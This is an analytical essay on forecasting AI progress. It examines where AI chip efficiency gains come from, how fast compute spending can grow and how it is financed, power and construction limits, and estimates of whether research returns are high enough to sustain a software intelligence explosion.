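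A different counting method substantially changes how much of the gain is attributed to each source. The Next Platform splits the same thousandfold gain into factors of 4 for shorter numbers, 100 for architecture and 2.5 for the manufacturing process. It counts the reduction from 32 bits to 8 as a factor of 4, whereas Dally squares that factor to get 16. Epoch AI's weighting by bits would likewise reduce Dally's 5,000 to 625.

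In all of these accounts, the manufacturing process contributes a small share of the gains. But Dally measures its contribution by performance per watt, which leaves out the larger number of transistors that fit on each chip. Without the extra transistors, chips would have had less room for the new multiplication circuits. His factor of 3 therefore shows that better transistors save less energy than they used to, which follows from the end of Dennard scaling. It understates the contribution of density.

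### Manufacturing cost and selling price

Rising transistor costs have had little effect on the price of AI chips so far because transistors account for little of that price. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, made up 13 percent of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for their AI chips in late 2025. It puts high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the logic dies, at 63 percent, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Most of the rest went on packaging.

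Nvidia also charges far more than its chips cost to make. Bajarin puts gross margins on graphics chips in the mid-70s percent, so production costs about 25 cents per dollar of revenue. If components account for all of that, logic costs about 3 cents and memory about 16. These figures are rough because the component shares cover four companies, while the margin is mainly for one.

Suppose the cost per transistor doubles, as in Bajarin's model, while the number of transistors stays the same. If Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, its prices would rise by about 3 percent. With performance per dollar growing 49 percent a year, a month of growth would make up for that. If Nvidia instead kept its percentage margin, its prices would rise by 13 percent, which would take about four months to make up.

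Memory prices are a bigger threat. Sims reports in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* that memory makers have quintupled their prices since 2025. High-bandwidth memory may have risen less than ordinary memory, but even a doubling would raise the price of an Nvidia chip by 16 percent if Nvidia kept its profit in dollars the same, or by 63 percent if it kept its percentage margin the same. The larger increase would cancel more than a year of progress. Epoch AI's index ends in 2025, so it misses most of the rise in memory prices.

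The index also mixes two kinds of price. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips it counts what customers pay, including Nvidia's margin. On the same scale as before, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88, about 2.5 times as much as the GB300. Some of that difference may come from better design, but Google's chip would score much lower if its price included a margin like Nvidia's.

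Margins can therefore change the price of compute without any change in technology. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75 to 50 percent, a chip that costs $25 to make would sell for $50 instead of $100, and performance per dollar would double. Competition could produce this one-time gain.

Shortages are currently pushing prices up. Reuters' *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC's base prices will rise by 5 to 10 percent, with increases of up to 10 percent even for the old 28 nm process. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that chip designers are preparing for increases of 10 to more than 20 percent across several manufacturers. The increases partly reflect more expensive materials, equipment and overseas factories. But demand clearly matters too, and the think tank CNAS (2026) found that it had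 more than offset the price reductions from greater efficiency.

### Which gains can repeat

Nvidia has little more to gain from complex instructions. Their overhead is now about 11 percent, so eliminating it would improve efficiency only about 1.1-fold.

There is still some room to shorten the numbers chips compute with. Epoch AI sees little or no room below 4 bits, while Dally thinks chips can go well below that, though he admits the next step will be harder than the early ones. To stay accurate, Nvidia's 4-bit format already cuts off rare extreme values, so that its 16 levels cover the range where most numbers lie, and gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale. Storing the scales raises the average length to 4.5 bits per number.

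Data from an Nvidia test chip allow a rough estimate of the gain from 2-bit numbers. Arithmetic used 47 percent of the chip's energy, and most of the rest went on moving data. With 2 bits instead of 4, the arithmetic would need a quarter of the energy and the data movement half. The total would fall to about 0.47/4 + 0.53/2, or 38 percent, which allows 2.6 times as many operations for the same energy. On Epoch AI's index, each operation would count for half as much, so the gain would be only 1.3-fold. Even that gain would be of no use if the models lost too much accuracy.

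Developers might be able to remove more than half of a network's weights, which Dally lists as a future direction. Larger packages can keep raising the performance of a single chip, but their cost rises with the amount of silicon and memory in them. Better transistors brought a threefold gain over 12 years, or about 10 percent a year, and Dally expects diminishing returns from them.

Faster memory and faster connections between chips, which peak operations don't measure, are a more promising source of improvement. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip reads all of the model's weights from memory for each token but uses each weight only once, so the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By this measure, the average chip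 in use got about 1.8 times better at running agents for the same peak performance. Automated researchers are agents, so the 49 percent may be too low for them.

Software also affects how fast a chip runs. Dally says six months of software tuning after the H100's release made it 2.5 to 3 times as fast on a standard set of tests. Such gains come quickly on a new chip and then run out, but each new generation makes more of them possible.

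Dally still expects Nvidia to be able to double performance with each generation. If a generation lasts two years, each chip's performance would grow 41 percent a year. The gain per dollar would be smaller if chips kept getting more expensive.

### What this does to forecasts

A fixed doubling time for hardware treats all of these sources as one process. The choice of rate then makes a large difference over ten years:

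| Assumption | Growth per year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend since 2023 | 49% (range 36–66%) | 54× (22–159×) |
| Doubling every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed | 32% | 16× |
| Only the transistor gains that Dally measured | about 10% | 2.5× |

The last row is pessimistic because it assumes chip design stops improving, and it uses energy savings as a stand-in for cost. The first row assumes designers will keep finding gains as large as those from shorter numbers and complex instructions. Something near the middle row seems the best default for the next decade, perhaps with a faster start while data centres switch to the newest chips. Progress is likely to come in sudden jumps when a new generation of chips arrives, with little in between.

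The difference matters more if scarce compute limits what automated researchers can achieve. A fixed yearly budget for new chips would buy 16 times as much compute after a decade under the middle assumption, but only 2.5 times as much under the last. Forecasts that assume a fixed rate of growth also tend to leave out memory prices and Nvidia's margin, either of which could change the price of compute more than a new manufacturing process does.

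Better data could settle much of this. For transistors, analysts would need each generation's manufacturing cost and wafer price, measured at the same age, along with the share of chips that work and the density that real products achieve. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) covers costs and prices for TSMC's 5, 3 and 2 nm processes, but much of the firm's detailed data is available only to subscribers. For AI chips, the most useful addition would be a quarterly measure of the price buyers actually pay to complete a fixed job, such as training a particular model to a given accuracy. If that price kept falling through 2026 and 2027 despite more expensive memory and wafers, it would be good evidence that chip designers can keep making compute cheaper without cheaper transistors.

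## How much more compute can spending buy?

With chips improving at 49 percent a year, a company on a fixed budget would need almost six years to increase its yearly purchases of compute tenfold. The developers of the largest language models have been increasing their training compute tenfold about every 17 months, mainly by spending more, and the sums are now comparable to the output of whole countries. Forecasts that rely on automated researchers also depend on how long this spending can keep growing, because those researchers run on the same chips.

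### How much of the growth is spending

Suppose compute grows by a factor g each year, spending by s and compute per dollar by p. Then g = s × p, so log g = log s + log p, and spending's share of the growth is log s / log g.

With Epoch AI's November 2026 figures of 5x a year for training compute and 3.5x for training cost, spending's share is 0.544/0.699, or 78 percent. The same method works for the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter, which has grown 2.5x a year since 2024:

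| | Training compute | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 5× | 2.5× |
| From spending | 3.5× | 1.68× |
| From more compute per dollar | 1.43× | 1.49× |
| Spending's share | 78% | 56% |

The 1.43 and the 1.68 were calculated by division rather than measured by Epoch AI, but both fit other data. The 1.43 is close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI measured for chips. The 1.68 is close to the growth in capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) at the hyperscalers, the companies that build data centres on the largest scale. Epoch AI calculates from the financial reports of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle that their capital expenditure has risen about 70 percent a year since 2023.

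The 78 percent is a rough figure. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the growth of training compute is 4x to 6x a year, so with cost growth held at 3.5x, the share could be from 70 to 90 percent. Costs have also been rising faster lately than the 2.4x a year that Epoch AI earlier estimated for the period since 2016.

Some of the extra money pays for longer training runs rather than more chips. Training runs for leading language models have become 1.4x longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. That leaves 3.5/1.4, or 2.5x a year, for using more hardware at once. Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and software. On current trends the longest runs will reach that length around 2027. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x.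 The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* finds nearly the same rate, 3.55x a year, by comparing the speed of the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with that of a data centre planned for OpenAI in 2026.

### Why spending can't keep multiplying

Leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's because they have been taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation. If they started at 20 percent and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. From then on, their compute could grow only about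 as fast as the world's.

To keep it growing 4x a year after that, the whole industry would have to raise its capital expenditure by a factor of 4/1.49, or 2.7, every year. It is already spending at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1 percent of world output and 3 percent of US output. The next table projects those shares from the end of 2026, assuming that output grows 5 percent a year in dollars:

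| AI capital expenditure equals | If it grows 1.7× a year | If it grows 2.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of US output | 2029 | 2028 |
| All US output | 2034 | 2030 |
| All world output | 2036 | 2031 |

No economy can spend all its output on data centres, so spending growth has to slow well before the dates in the last two rows, unless AI makes output grow far faster than 5 percent a year.

Individual companies reach their limits sooner. The hyperscalers' operating cash flow, the cash their business brings in before investment, has grown only 23 percent a year. On Epoch AI's trend lines, their capital expenditure overtook their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point by June, and on current trends Alphabet and Meta will pass it in 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. After that, they can increase spending only by using savings, borrowing, or selling new shares.

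The developers have a similar problem. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute grows 4x a year and reaches nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with revenue of $17 billion that quarter. If its compute spending keeps quadrupling each year while its revenue triples, its compute spending will equal its revenue by mid-2028. If revenue only doubles, that will happen in the first half of 2027.

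Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to nearly stop growing after 2027. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, it rises from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. But analysts' forecasts have been much too low before. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July.

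The stock of computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose sales of computing power have been growing 2.5x a year, spending then goes flat, and nobody retires old chips. The installed stock would still grow 1.9x in the first year and 1.7x in the second, because each year's purchases would add to the existing stock and the same budget would buy more computing power than the year before. Growth would then fall gradually towards 1.49x a year, the rate at which chips improve.

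### The finances of late 2026

In early November 2026, Anthropic published detailed accounts as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Over the same period, it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

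That loss was due to a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The cost of compute is more concerning. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeded what it had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices.

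Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, which the company can comfortably cover with its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, but paying for the later years will take much more revenue.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). Four quarters of 47 percent growth would still multiply revenue by 4.7, slightly more than the yearly growth in Anthropic's compute spending.

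Lenders are taking on more of the risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. That would be about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Together, hyperscalers, chipmakers and data-centre operators borrow more in a year than most governments do.

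The Bank also thinks AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. If so, the boom is making the borrowing that funds it more expensive. But the Bank does not predict a crash, and it found that recent falls in technology shares had had limited effects on other markets.

### Power and construction

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and takes roughly two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimates. The world's AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

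OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity tripled each year while computing power quadrupled, so compute per watt improved about 1.33x a year. If that rate holds for the whole industry and sales of computing power keep growing 2.5x a year, the power needed for each year's new chips will almost double annually. By this rough projection, the industry would be adding more than 20 times as much power capacity per year in five years as it does now.

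Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the time between planning an expansion and using it:

| Step | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
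| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The argument for a slowdown is that investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for a much larger one. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. On this reasoning, a developer that would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 gets it around 2035.

So far, investors have been less patient than this argument assumes. Epoch AI made the forecast in September 2025, when OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2x a year in dollar terms. OpenAI has since said it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth many times its revenue. Some projects also finish far ahead of schedule. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

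However, construction may be starting to slow the growth of the largest data centres. The record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest in November 2026, Colossus 2, had as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Two more doublings would take the record to the equivalent of 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI names as a larger successor, should reach only 3.7 million by then. Another site could still overtake Hyperion.

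Developers can get around limits on a single site by spreading a training run over several. They may have to, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system would eventually need 9 gigawatts of power, almost five times what all of OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much later AI would reach certain abilities if compute grew more slowly. They measure ability by METR's time horizon at 50 percent reliability, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

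Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is software efficiency and E is experiment compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute, as transformative AI did in Cotra's forecast. The second is the standard research equation with experiment compute in place of researchers, so a company that spends more on compute also gets better algorithms.

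The growth rate of software is therefore proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experiment compute grows steadily, software growth settles at the rate that keeps this ratio constant, which is λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, g. Then

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and the software stays the same. If γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

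Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.45, and in a side calculation they use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, ten times the training compute with unchanged software multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments multiplies it by nearly 8 once the software has caught up. On a log scale, more than half of the benefit of extra compute comes directly from larger training runs, and nearly all the rest depends on experiments continuing to grow.

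Under the model, γ should stay the same as compute rises. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation. Adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute raised this to 95 percent.

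That only moderately supports the model. Two families are a small sample, and the researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from other tests instead of measuring them. The line also seemed to flatten a little for the largest models. If it did, further compute would help less than the formula predicts.

For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by *The Information* in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Compared with a simple extension of the trend:

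- AI completes one-week tasks with 50 percent reliability about 2 years later.
- It completes one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.
- It completes one-month tasks with 80 percent reliability 7 years later.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls after the slowdown. Suppose compute starts growing half as fast, so that each doubling of the time horizon takes 14 months instead of 7. A milestone that is two doublings away at that point arrives 14 months late, while one that is six doublings away arrives three and a half years late. If the benefit of extra compute shrinks for larger models, as the flattening suggests, the delays grow much longer, from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

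These delays assume that only compute limits software progress. In the second equation, adding researchers makes no difference, whether they are people or AI systems. Whitfill and colleagues say explicitly that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their forecast can't be evidence against one. It describes what a slowdown would do if compute bottlenecks were strong, or until automated researchers overcame them. They also tried a version in which a growing human staff contributes to research, still without automated researchers. In that version, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

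The estimated timing of the slowdown may already be out of date, because OpenAI made its projections before AI revenue surged in 2026. A later slowdown would shorten all the delays.

### Could AI pay for its own growth?

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that it rose in 2026 from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion by August. Suppose it keeps tripling each year and the companies spend a constant share of it on compute. If compute per dollar also grows 1.49x a year, their compute will grow about 4.5x a year, close to the recent pace. Their combined revenue would pass an annual rate of $900 billion by August 2028, nearly as much as the whole industry now spends on chips and data centres.

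The companies could not keep growing this fast for long without transforming the economy. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling each year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, but they do not consider this a reasonable forecast. They treat each further year of tripling as evidence that AI is on a different path from earlier technologies, whose growth slowed as their markets filled up.

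Companies can also borrow against revenue they don't have yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in infrastructure, announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders have since provided nearly all of that sum. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion carries 5.75 percent interest. Lenders wanted 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks this protection and is last in line to be repaid from Anthropic's payments.

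Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but the evidence for later years is weaker. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. At the first deal's price, that would cost up to about $700 billion, more than twice the hyperscalers' bond issues in 2026. If a large AI developer stopped paying, its suppliers would lose a customer and owe money to its lenders at the same time, the kind of connection that worries the Bank of England.

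The next two years should show whether revenue can keep up:

| | Spending keeps growing | Spending levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2027 | over $300 billion | under $200 billion |
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, 2028 | about $2.2 trillion | about $1.2 trillion |
| Yearly growth in computing power sold, 2028 | about 2.5× | about 1.5× |

A slowdown will probably show up first in revenue, because signed contracts can keep construction going for a year or more after growth has weakened. Chip sales are harder to interpret, because a weak quarter could just mean that buyers are waiting for the next generation of chips. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is already falling below 2.5x a year, but the change is not statistically significant, and the data don't yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

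Rental prices would help to identify the cause of a slowdown in compute growth. They rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which suggests that customers wanted more compute than the industry could supply. If growth slows while prices keep rising, the likely limits are factories, power and construction. If growth slows and prices fall, customers are no longer willing to pay for much more compute.

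## Do extra researchers outrun rising difficulty?

If spending on compute levels off, faster progress will have to come from research that improves chips and software. That research gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. Automated researchers can keep accelerating a field only while its returns to research effort, r, stay above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative effort more than doubles the technology's performance. Forecasters estimate r from history, and chips have the longest record.

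### How many researchers Moore's law took

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the start.

Bloom and colleagues estimated the "effective" number of chip researchers by dividing what leading chip companies spent on research and development each year by the pay of highly educated workers. This is the number of researchers the companies could have hired with that money. That number rose while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35 percent a year, so each researcher's contribution to that growth fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. Research productivity also fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for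 reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that this result depends on the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity per researcher rose about 64,000-fold from 1971 to 2014, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast by the end of that period. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted added years of life instead of percentage growth, which makes their results hard to compare across fields.

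This objection matters less for r, because calculating r requires only the number of times transistor counts and research effort doubled, not a count of ideas.

The measure of effort is a bigger problem. Only about 10 percent of Intel's patents in the 2010s were for semiconductors, and when Bloom and colleagues counted only semiconductor research, the 18-fold increase shrank to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining research went into products like solar cells and sensors, that the most talented people moved to software, and that ageing companies became less efficient. With all these adjustments, transistor research would have become easier over time. They offer this to show how uncertain the figure is, and consider it extremely unlikely that the effort needed per doubling stayed constant.

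### The same figures as evidence for acceleration

When a field advances at a steady pace, growth in effort exactly offsets rising difficulty. In the notation of the research equation, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. Since r = λ/β,

r = growth rate of the technology / growth rate of research effort

An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same period the transistor count doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5, far above the threshold. Each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the one before.

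The 18-fold increase and the r of 5 describe the same history, in which ideas got much harder to find but a faster-growing research staff could have more than made up for it. If the industry had kept its 1971 research staff throughout, the equation (with λ = 1) gives only about ten doublings of the transistor count by 2014, instead of the actual 21. But if the staff had doubled with each doubling of the transistor count, each doubling would have taken only 57 percent as long as the last. Starting from a first doubling of two years, all 21 would have fitted into less than five years. No chip industry could have built factories that fast, but the limit would have been construction rather than the rising difficulty of research.

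Most of the criticisms of the 18-fold figure make r larger. If effort grew only 8-fold, r is 7. Including research that Bloom and colleagues left out, such as work at universities and equipment makers, could make r smaller. But r would fall to 1 only if effort had also doubled 21 times, a two-million-fold increase. The finding that r is well above 1 for transistor counts is therefore robust.

A fall in research productivity is not enough to estimate r. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen about 5 percent a year since the 1930s, not much slower than in chips. Research effort grew 4.3 percent a year, while total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rose only 33 percent between 1970 and 2019. Dividing the annual growth of total factor productivity by that of research effort gives an r between 0.1 and 0.2. Guzey and colleagues consider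 total factor productivity a terrible measure of innovation because it misses much of the value of things like the internet, so the true r could be considerably higher.

### Why the record for chips may not carry forward

More transistors help automated researchers mainly by making compute cheaper. For most of the history of chips the two went together, but cost per transistor has fallen much less since the 28 nm generation, and r falls with it:

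| Measure of progress | Period | r |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | about 5 |
| Price per transistor, in the 38-year record that Farmer and Lafond used | mostly before 28 nm | about 7 |
| Price per transistor in Apple's phone chips | 2013–2024 | about 2 |
| Cost per transistor in Google's chart | since 28 nm | about 0 |

The last three rows assume that research effort grew 6.8 percent a year throughout, doubling about once a decade. This continues Bloom and colleagues' trend past the end of their data. If effort has grown faster since 2014, the return in Apple's chips is even lower. Most of the fall in Apple's prices also came before the 5 nm generation, so r at today's leading edge is probably close to zero by this measure.

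Chip design looks better. The price-performance of AI chips has grown 49 percent a year, which would imply an r of about 6 if design research were growing at the same 6.8 percent. But design research has probably grown much faster, since AI chips became a large business only recently. If it grew 30 percent a year, r would be 1.5. The historical figure of 5 is therefore a poor guide to what automated chip researchers could achieve. Few easy improvements to the manufacturing process remain, and nobody has measured the returns to design research well.

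### Estimates for AI software

Software has no equivalent of the transistor count, so in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill measured progress by how quickly the training compute needed for a given result fell. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more.

Chan and colleagues studied language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate was 1.89 for language models (90 percent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for image recognition (0.73 to 2.09).

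Papers are a weak proxy for research effort, because ideas move between fields. Today's language models depend on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network, and this technique owes much to research on image recognition. A count of language papers misses that work. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. They used logarithmic growth rates, so that 1.1 a year means multiplying by e^1.1, or 3:

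- OpenAI's staff grew 0.85 a year (2.3-fold) and its compute spending 1.3 a year (3.7-fold).
- About two thirds of the research money went on compute, so research effort grew 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year.
- Software efficiency grew about 1.1 a year, which makes r about 0.96.

For the same field, r is 1.89 with one measure of effort and 0.96 with the other. The second measure is also incomplete, because it leaves out academic research, whose ideas OpenAI's researchers use. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r.

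The data on progress are just as limited. Ho and Whitfill had one average growth rate for each field instead of a yearly record, so they had to assume a constant pace. That assumption may be wrong, because progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The equation comes from studies of whole economies, where the number of researchers grows a few percent a year, and it might not hold when research labour grows a thousandfold in a few years. None of these estimates includes the threefold reduction for scarce experiment compute.

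Computer chess has better data, because chess ratings record progress continuously. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, a leading chess program, and estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. They warn that simply dividing growth rates would overstate r, probably by a lot. That method is accurate only when the pace of progress is steady, and it overestimates r when progress is slowing and underestimates it when progress is speeding up.

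Their estimates for other software are much less precise:

| Software | 90 percent interval for r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under given limits | 0.25–3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The chess estimate has a narrow range, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho say there is only weak evidence that extra effort caused the progress, because they could not rule out that progress attracted more effort.

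None of these fields shows returns as high as those for transistor counts. Most estimates fall between 0.8 and 2, where a small error can change the prediction from fading progress to acceleration.

### Two conditions instead of one

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers are equal to one strong researcher. Karthik Tadepalli of the AI policy research group GovAI points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks.

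Progress accelerates indefinitely only if AI's capability (the range of tasks it can do) and its efficiency (how much work it does with a given amount of compute) both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Efficiency gains have the same effect as adding automated researchers, and without them the workforce can't keep up with rising difficulty.

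Each part has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another, as in Tadepalli's formula for a company's research capacity. The lower σ is, the faster the share of tasks that only humans can do has to shrink.

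Tadepalli uses the number of staff at leading AI companies to measure research effort, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 in natural log units. He estimates that efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. On METR's updated set of tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days since 2023. He uses the faster trend, which comes to 1.93 a year. To turn a longer horizon into a larger share of tasks, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He also needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. Above four hours, he assumes that

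human-only share ∝ h^(−k)

where h is the time horizon and k is 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then removes about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

Some of the growth in the horizon came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software, based on the work of Whitfill and colleagues. The human-only share therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or 1.16 a year, which would leave less than a third of it after one year. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are about 1.16/(0.39 × 0.86), or 3.45.

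The data behind this estimate are thin. Tadepalli estimated k from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, which cuts the capability returns to about 1.4. METR's task set includes 31 tasks with estimated lengths of at least eight hours, but only five of those lengths come from timing people. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

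Figures from Anthropic suggest a slower decline in the human-only share. The part of its research and development that AI did not complete largely by itself fell from 99 to 74 percent between March and August 2026. That is about 0.7 a year, compared with 2.5 in Tadepalli's calculation before he removes the effect of larger training runs. At 0.7, the capability returns would be just below 1. Five months is a short period, though, and the figures measure what AI did at the company, which may be less than it could have done. The comparison still suggests that the capability condition is less certain to hold than the estimate of 3.45 implies.

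Tadepalli's own uncertainty is wide. With 95 percent confidence, the efficiency returns lie between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. He drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs and checked which conditions they met:

| | Efficiency above 1 | Efficiency at or below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability above 1** | 49% | 37% |
| **Capability at or below 1** | 7% | 7% |

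Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different percentage. His model also leaves out experiment compute and the possibility that AI will become much better than people at choosing research directions.

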